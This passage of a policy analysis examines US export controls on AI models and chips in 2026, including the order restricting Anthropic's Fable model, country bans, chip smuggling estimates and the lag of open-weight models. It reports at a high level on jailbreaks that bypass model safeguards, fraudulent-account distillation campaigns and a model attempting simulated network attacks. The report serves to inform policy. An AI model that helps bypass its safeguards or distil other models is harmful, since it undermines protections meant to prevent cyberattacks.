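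Anthropic's other commitments could matter more. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and to let officials test the fixes. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

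Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such bypasses. Its draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

On the first criterion, a bypass scores low if weaker models already give the same help. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low. A government that used this scale would have to check whether weaker models gave the same help before it acted.

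All these measures are domestic controls, and none of them depends on a user's nationality.

### Was the order a way to get the safeguard?

The order may still have produced these improvements by pressuring the company. Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, and officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. The government had first asked for a fix or a complete withdrawal. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the real goal was to block everyone, including Americans, and that export control was just the legal tool.

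The sequence of events fits this explanation. Officials say Anthropic first dismissed the problem, and within 18 days of the order it had trained a new classifier and made its commitments. But Anthropic says it was always willing to fix problems, and nobody can know how quickly it would have acted after an ordinary request. Anthropic had cut off the South Korean company when the government asked, although the White House says it threatened export controls in that case too.

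On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had requested this without sending an export control letter. The request may have carried more weight because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process that President Trump set up on 2 June.

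If the order worked as leverage, it helped by making a company adopt a domestic control sooner. A law that let the government block an unsafe release could create the same pressure without singling out foreigners. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The order's success as leverage would therefore support a domestic law more than it would support restricting foreign access.

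### What the case shows about added effect

To measure what a restriction on foreigners adds, researchers would want to compare a period when only Americans could use the models with one when everyone could. Fable had no American-only period, because American and foreign customers lost access at the same time. With Mythos 5, approved American institutions had access from 26 June while foreign partners did not. But those institutions had passed a selection process, and most other Americans had no access either.

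The order also added less to existing restrictions than its wording suggests. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, so the people who newly lost access were mainly users in allied countries, foreigners in the United States and, because of the shutdown, Americans. Anthropic's blocking may have had gaps. The Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access, which would be a reason to strengthen checks on users. Excluding Canadians or Germans would help only if attackers were using accounts in those countries.

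No one has published an estimate of attacks that the order prevented. Fable had been public for only three days, so there was no established level of misuse to compare with the following weeks. Attacks can also take weeks to plan and longer to discover.

Even an effective restriction might have had too small an effect to detect. In the previous section's invented calculation, the most favourable example removed 12 units of harm a year, or about 0.6 units in 18 days. With strong safeguards and the same availability of substitutes, the reduction over 18 days is 0.06 units.

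The order at first worked poorly as a way to gain time for defence, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to repair software. From 26 June the approved institutions had a few days' lead over the general public, but Glasswing had given its partners the same kind of lead before the order.

The case does provide good evidence that a provider that does not know its users' nationality cannot quickly carry out a ban based on nationality, so such an order can become a ban on everyone. Travel bans rarely have this problem because border officials check passports. Providers could build similar checks in advance, but they would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

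### Costs to defenders

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported their argument that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency days earlier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

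These models can do a lot of defensive work. Mozilla said it used the earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. Swire argues that weaker defences abroad also endanger the United States, because an attacker can break into a foreign partner's network and move from there into an American one. A restriction meant to protect Americans could therefore expose them to more attacks.

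But the signatories' argument also suggests that the loss was limited. According to CyberScoop, they said that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other leading models. If other models were nearly as useful, attackers lost little from the order, and so did defenders who could switch to them. Anthropic's other models also stayed online. The loss was probably larger for Glasswing partners, who had a version with fewer safeguards, and for teams that had to stop in the middle of a project. The claim that the order harmed defenders is plausible, but nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired, and the order's benefits haven't been measured either.

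The order also affected the people who build and test AI. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's newest models, and the same could happen at any laboratory that receives a similar letter. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The article recommends vetting employees according to how much damage each employee's access could cause, and notes that defence companies have long managed foreign staff this way.

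### Did the order push users to other suppliers?

Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling for more control over the AI their countries depend on (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order undercut the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

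Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order pushed users towards other suppliers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Chinese technology. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

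These examples show that competitors used the order in their marketing, but not that it led them to develop new models, since developing a large model takes longer than a day or two. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before the June order. A better test would compare how many of Anthropic's foreign and American customers left after the shutdown, but no such figures are public.

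Governments that want independence can also find it hard to achieve. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British security think tank RUSI expects the order to encourage national AI projects and greater use of open-weight models, but doubts that countries can become fully independent. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists remained strong despite the dispute. In the short term, then, the order probably changed plans and contracts more than it changed which models people used.

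Any lasting move to open-weight models would put more use beyond developers' control. It would also weaken the next restriction, because more foreign users would already have a substitute. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that there was a real argument for the order, since a hostile group that got past Mythos's safeguards could gain an advantage against financial systems and infrastructure. But they object that allies also learn from such orders not to depend on American models. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the government's handling of the matter to Semafor by pointing to how quickly it had resolved its concerns.

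### Does acting on a safety report discourage the next one?

Like the Omicron travel bans, the order followed a report by people who had looked for a danger and disclosed it. The bans hurt South Africa, which had made the report itself, whereas in this case Amazon made the report and Anthropic lost its product. Amazon also stood to lose, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models.

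The order could discourage or encourage future reports. An outside researcher who expects a private warning to end in a worldwide shutdown might stay silent or tell only the developer. But officials said Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously, which gives other companies a reason to respond to such warnings quickly. A competitor might also become more willing to report a rival's weaknesses to the government.

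No available source documents a fall in safety reports after the order. The closest thing to evidence is that an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Amazon has since joined the work on the common rating scale, and Anthropic has opened a new channel for outside researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards.

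## What happened when AI services were blocked by country

Companies and governments blocked AI services by country well before the June 2026 order, and some blocks lasted long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The studies measured how much people used a service or how much work they did. None measured attacks or fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

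On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban was meant to protect privacy, but because it began so suddenly, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in countries that kept access.

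*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It used the same difference-in-differences method as Fang and colleagues' study of the Wuhan lockdown. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then returned to normal. There was no change among Italians who listed no organisation.

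Some people also appeared to be getting round the ban. An index of Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 52 points above the level predicted from other EU countries on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the first working week. Use of one part of Tor, a network that conceals users' internet addresses, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that Italians had briefly lost time looking for a way round the ban.

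Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. The earlier finding that releases fell by half therefore deserves little weight. It also concerned a rare event in only part of the sample.

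*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban, using data on 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. Output in Italy was 6.4% lower during the ban. Among the quarter of programmers who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

The two teams disagree about whether beginners did more or less without ChatGPT. The longer period does not fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in the first week alone. They also used different comparison countries and a narrower definition of beginners, and they counted how much each person did, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything on a given day.

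If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the ban reduced use of ChatGPT even though some people evaded it. But there were few substitutes at the time. Google's Bard reached the EU only in July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude in 2024. GitHub's coding assistant was still available, but output fell by similar amounts whether or not it could help with a project. A ban on one chatbot today would probably have a smaller effect, because users could switch to many others or download an open-weight model.

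A fall in programmers' output is a drawback of the ban. It matters for safety mainly because it suggests that some people stopped using the service. Unskilled attackers might depend most on a model's help and be least able to get round a block. If so, even an imperfect block could stop some of them, but neither team tested this.

### Use by scientists in blocked countries

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China also restricts it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how often scientists used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They applied the software to preprints, research papers posted online before peer review. They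 counted a preprint as lacking legal access only if none of its authors had it, so that group excludes papers that a co-author with legal access could have polished.

ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot for about ten weeks after its release, and in that period its use did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. By August 2023, the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot that was legal in China, opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

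Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. It did not prevent widespread use, but Chinese scientists may have more reason than Americans to want help with their English, so use might have been even higher without the restriction. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted countries. But demand may also differ between countries such as China and South Korea, so the comparison does not show how much use the restriction prevented.

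The measure is also imperfect. The software flagged about 2–4% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, and some later authors may have used other models.

Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes and gives a provider no reason for concern. Someone planning a cyberattack may need a model's help for weeks and has to send requests that could reveal the plan. The scientists' experience suggests that getting an account was fairly easy, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could keep one. An attacker may, however, be willing to spend more time and money than a scientist.

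### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but companies from excluded countries still got access, for example through foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the change as the first public move by a major American AI company to exclude customers by foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions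 in revenue.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals to do it with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Commercial resellers had supplied much of the access, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

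The reported numbers then grew. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported Anthropic's accusation against operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In September, Anthropic published further figures, which *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) collected. The last column gives averages calculated from these figures.

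| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

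The increase since February could mean more copying, better detection or both. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls. But other American sources make similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying several American models.

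China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. He is right that distillation is common, but this does not address whether the companies used false accounts.

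The ownership rule may have worked on companies willing to obey it, but if Anthropic's account is right, it did not keep out those determined to copy Claude. American encryption controls followed a similar pattern.

The safety concern with copying a model is that the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says copies are unlikely to keep those safeguards, but it has not published a measurement of how much more dangerous distillation made any particular model. If distillation did make a model more dangerous, leaks from a restricted service would have helped create a substitute for that service. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, one of Moonshot's Kimi models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. How much of Kimi's ability came from Claude is unknown.

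### Dangerous users who reached the models

Other evidence concerns people who wanted to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to automate much of its hacking and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, Chinese researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences in Taiwan.

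These cases are better evidence about safety than the studies of programmers and scientists, because they show that some dangerous users got past the restrictions. They don't show what share did, because the report would not include people the restrictions stopped or attackers Anthropic failed to notice.

Some of the threats did not depend on location. One criminal in the report was a French speaker who stole data from companies and sold stolen payment-card records. A ban on Chinese or Russian customers would not cover someone in France.

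Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to help with hacking. But attackers had much less opportunity to misuse these models than older ones, because Fable had been available for only about two months of the period and Mythos only to selected organisations.

### How a leaky block compares with a partial travel ban

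For direct misuse, a block that stops half of attackers can prevent about half of their attacks if they have no substitute, as explained earlier. Distillation is different because a rival needs to collect a large number of answers. If it wants N answers and can collect a of them a day, a block that stops a share c of its requests lengthens the work from N/a days to

N/(a × (1 − c)).

At Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day, collecting 16 million would take ten days. Blocking 90% of requests would stretch this to 100 days, and blocking 99% would stretch it to 1,000 days. Travel bans that block the same shares of infected arrivals delay an outbreak by only about ten and 20 days, respectively, when infections double every three days. The delays are shorter because infections abroad multiply by themselves, unlike a company's requests.

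This advantage disappears if the company can keep expanding its network of accounts. If its traffic also doubled every three days, blocking 90% would again delay the company by only about ten days. The example also assumes that each answer is equally useful, but a company might choose its questions more carefully after losing access, or settle for a weaker copy trained on fewer answers.

A block could also help by making copying more expensive and easier to detect. A company that cannot open an ordinary account has to pay resellers or manage many false accounts. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A provider has a good chance of noticing that level of use, which averages roughly 850 exchanges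 a day per account.

But a block may also hide users whom the provider could otherwise watch. The resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. Canada's ban on flights from India had a similar weakness, because travellers could still arrive through third countries. A Chinese company with an account in its own name would be easier to monitor, though one planning to break the rules against copying would have reason to hide anyway.

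### Did identity checks and monitoring do more than location blocks?

The best evidence that safeguards covering every user can do more than location blocks comes from the campaigns to copy Claude.

In February Anthropic said it had built software to recognise coordinated requests and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people most often used to create fraudulent accounts. Much larger campaigns followed from May to July, so these measures did not stop large-scale copying, although it might have been worse without them.

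Further safeguards seem to have worked better. EconoTimes reports that, according to early results Anthropic released in October, they cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If the reduction applied evenly to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have fallen to between 1.5 million and 15 million. The effect on other users appears small. Anthropic said the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, though some developers had to change their software.

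Anthropic's location rules were already in force during the large campaigns, and the reported fall came only after the new safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards reduced copying beyond what the location rules alone had achieved. But the figures come from Anthropic, cover a short period and have no comparison group. Some of the fall could also reflect copying that had become harder to detect. Companies can adapt quickly, as MiniMax did when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

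The October result also provides little evidence about identity checks in particular, and no published study appears to isolate their effect. Attackers can get around such checks by using a real customer's account. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the victim's identity at sign-up would not have prevented this, but monitoring could reveal a change in how the account was used.

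Location rules and monitoring can also work together. The rules give a provider a reason to close an account before it does any harm, and monitoring helps find the accounts that break them. To measure the added effect of the location rules, researchers would need to know how much harm continued under monitoring alone.

AI companies could produce much of the missing evidence. A provider could introduce identity checks in some countries a few months before others and compare the rate of harmful requests per thousand users in the two groups, much as economists compared Italy with its neighbours. Anthropic could publish the same rate for the months before and after its ownership rule. Researchers would also need to follow some of the blocked users to other services, because a fall in harmful requests to Claude would not make anyone safer if the same people sent them to another model.

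## Evidence from controls on chips and from the gap between models

Controls on chip exports do little to stop an individual attacker, who needs only a few chips to run a published model. But they can slow foreign developers, who need far more chips to train one, and so delay when other companies develop a dangerous ability. If one of those companies then publishes its model's weights, the public also gets the ability later than it otherwise would. American domestic rules cannot easily cause this delay because they have little power over a company in Beijing that trains a model on its own chips.

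### How the American rules developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced chips, computers and chipmaking equipment. Restricting the equipment matters because China could otherwise use it to make chips to replace the lost imports.

The rules then changed direction several times. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, recounts that BIS tightened them in October 2023 and that Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025, BIS required a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China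 of chips in the class of the H200, which is better than the Chinese alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying those chips too.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set tiered licence requirements for chips worldwide. It also added a control on model weights, but only for certain advanced closed models, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

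Throughout this period Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that a company headquartered in China needed a licence to obtain advanced chips even for use elsewhere. But BIS's earlier opinions on remote access left rented computing power outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asia after the H20 restriction.

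The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left this route open on purpose. Leaving it open let the government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and preserved access that Washington could withdraw later.

An interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 before the public could comment, closes much of the route. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters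 there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips can run models on a modest scale but are far too few to train one near the frontier. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

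The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. The commerce secretary cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The new rule is too recent to have measurable effects.

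### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods. For the first, the researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because investigators find similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market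 by the number of chips each sells, and got about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, and the researchers consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, and the missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

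Other estimates are lower but have wide, overlapping ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Using this and other reports, it estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's second method also builds on the CNAS work, so the three estimates are not independent.

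Trade records separately suggest that smuggling was substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. However, a mismatch in trade records can have other causes.

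Rented chips are harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out their chips, then the capacity reserved for leading American laboratories. The remaining total, about 9 million, is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent. It is nearly 14 times the median smuggling estimate, but other customers use much of it. Renting could therefore matter more than smuggling, but this calculation cannot establish whether it does.

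Renting also has drawbacks for developers, who share the capacity with other customers and depend on the operator's timetable, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes. For safety, though, a rented chip has an advantage over a smuggled one because the operator can identify the customer and cut off access. If the November rule leads Chinese companies to buy smuggled or Chinese chips instead, American authorities will lose this way of seeing who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a system of customer checks to know how Chinese companies use computing power at all.

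### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the American share at 96% for the last quarter of 2025, but that figure counts chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, wherever their users are.

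Chinese production is too small to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith cites estimates that put Huawei's output at 1–2% of American production. If these estimates are right, Chinese developers' computing power over the next few years will depend mainly on imports, smuggling and renting. Smuggling alone is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap significantly, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

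Developers themselves have complained of the shortage. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Such statements are useful evidence that the controls cause difficulty, although a company also gains prestige if people think it achieved its results with few chips.

The controls do not explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. The Chinese government's resistance to the H20 and H200 also reduced imports.

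### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the closest thing to a measurement of delay. Researchers calculate how much earlier a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. Because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models and American companies make the leading closed ones, the lag also roughly shows how far behind Chinese developers are.

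Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing models released up to June on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag also depends on whether the test questions are public.

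| Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
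| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public benchmarks overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. For safety, the cybersecurity figures matter more than the general ones. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed by its own measure, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's newer range. The two organisations used different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened again.

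A single release can also change the gap suddenly. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) cites a forecast that the gap on one general index would fall from 12 points to three once Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Before that, Chinese companies had gone two months without a major release, while American companies had made several.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

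In July 2026 two government bodies, UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The best-known result of their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that Kimi K3 could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into full control of the program. But the test also gave credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%.

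The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

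The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberately built route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks without human help, once someone has given it a way in. They also derived its overall cyber score from a single benchmark, so it is less certain than other models' scores.

The value of further restrictions thus depends on the target. Attackers already have a less reliable substitute that anyone can download for breaking into a poorly defended small business, but in July they had none for taking over an up-to-date browser.

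### Why the lag is not the effect of the controls

Researchers can observe how far Chinese developers lag with chip controls in place, but not how far they would have lagged without them. If the observed lag is three months, the controls may have added two months to a lag of one, or they may have had no effect. They may even have shortened a lag of four months by spurring the developers to work harder. Studies of travel bans have the same problem, because researchers can't observe the same epidemic without the ban.

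A simple calculation gives a sense of what a chip shortage could do. Suppose that better methods divide the computing power needed for a model of given quality by g each year. A developer with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have can build that model t years late, when g^t = k. This gives

t = ln(k)/ln(g).

This is the delay formula for a partial travel ban, with improvement in training methods replacing growth of the outbreak abroad. The delay is shorter when the methods improve faster.

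Barnett's range for g, mentioned earlier, runs from three to 60. The table shows the delay for each end of it.

| Cut in a developer's computing power | Delay if g is 3 | Delay if g is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 4 months | 1 month |
| Half | 8 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 7 months |

The first row is also a rough guide to the effect of smuggling. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, they may have shortened the delay by one to four months. That is a large part of the controls' benefit if, without smuggling, the controls would have halved China's computing power.

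The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If developers in both countries used the same share of it for training, China would be six to 22 months behind according to the formula. The measured lags in general ability are mostly shorter. Part of the difference may come from chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, because the estimate of China's share is based on where chips are located. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers, which may explain some of the difference too. Published research also helps developers that are behind, since they can avoid repeating other people's failed experiments.

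Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distilling American models may shorten the general lag, as the previous section described, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits. A distilled model would learn little about hacking if filters blocked the American model's answers about it. In that case, some of the longer lag in cybersecurity would be due to American companies' safeguards rather than chip controls.

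The quiet period in autumn 2026 followed American companies' stronger measures against copying, and critics took it as proof that Chinese progress depended on distillation. 佘 replies that Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro with the new defences in place, and also mentions Chinese companies' disadvantages in computing power and money. Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because developers often go two months without a major release and Moonshot could have collected the answers it needed before the defences improved.

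### Did the controls slow Chinese developers or spur them on?

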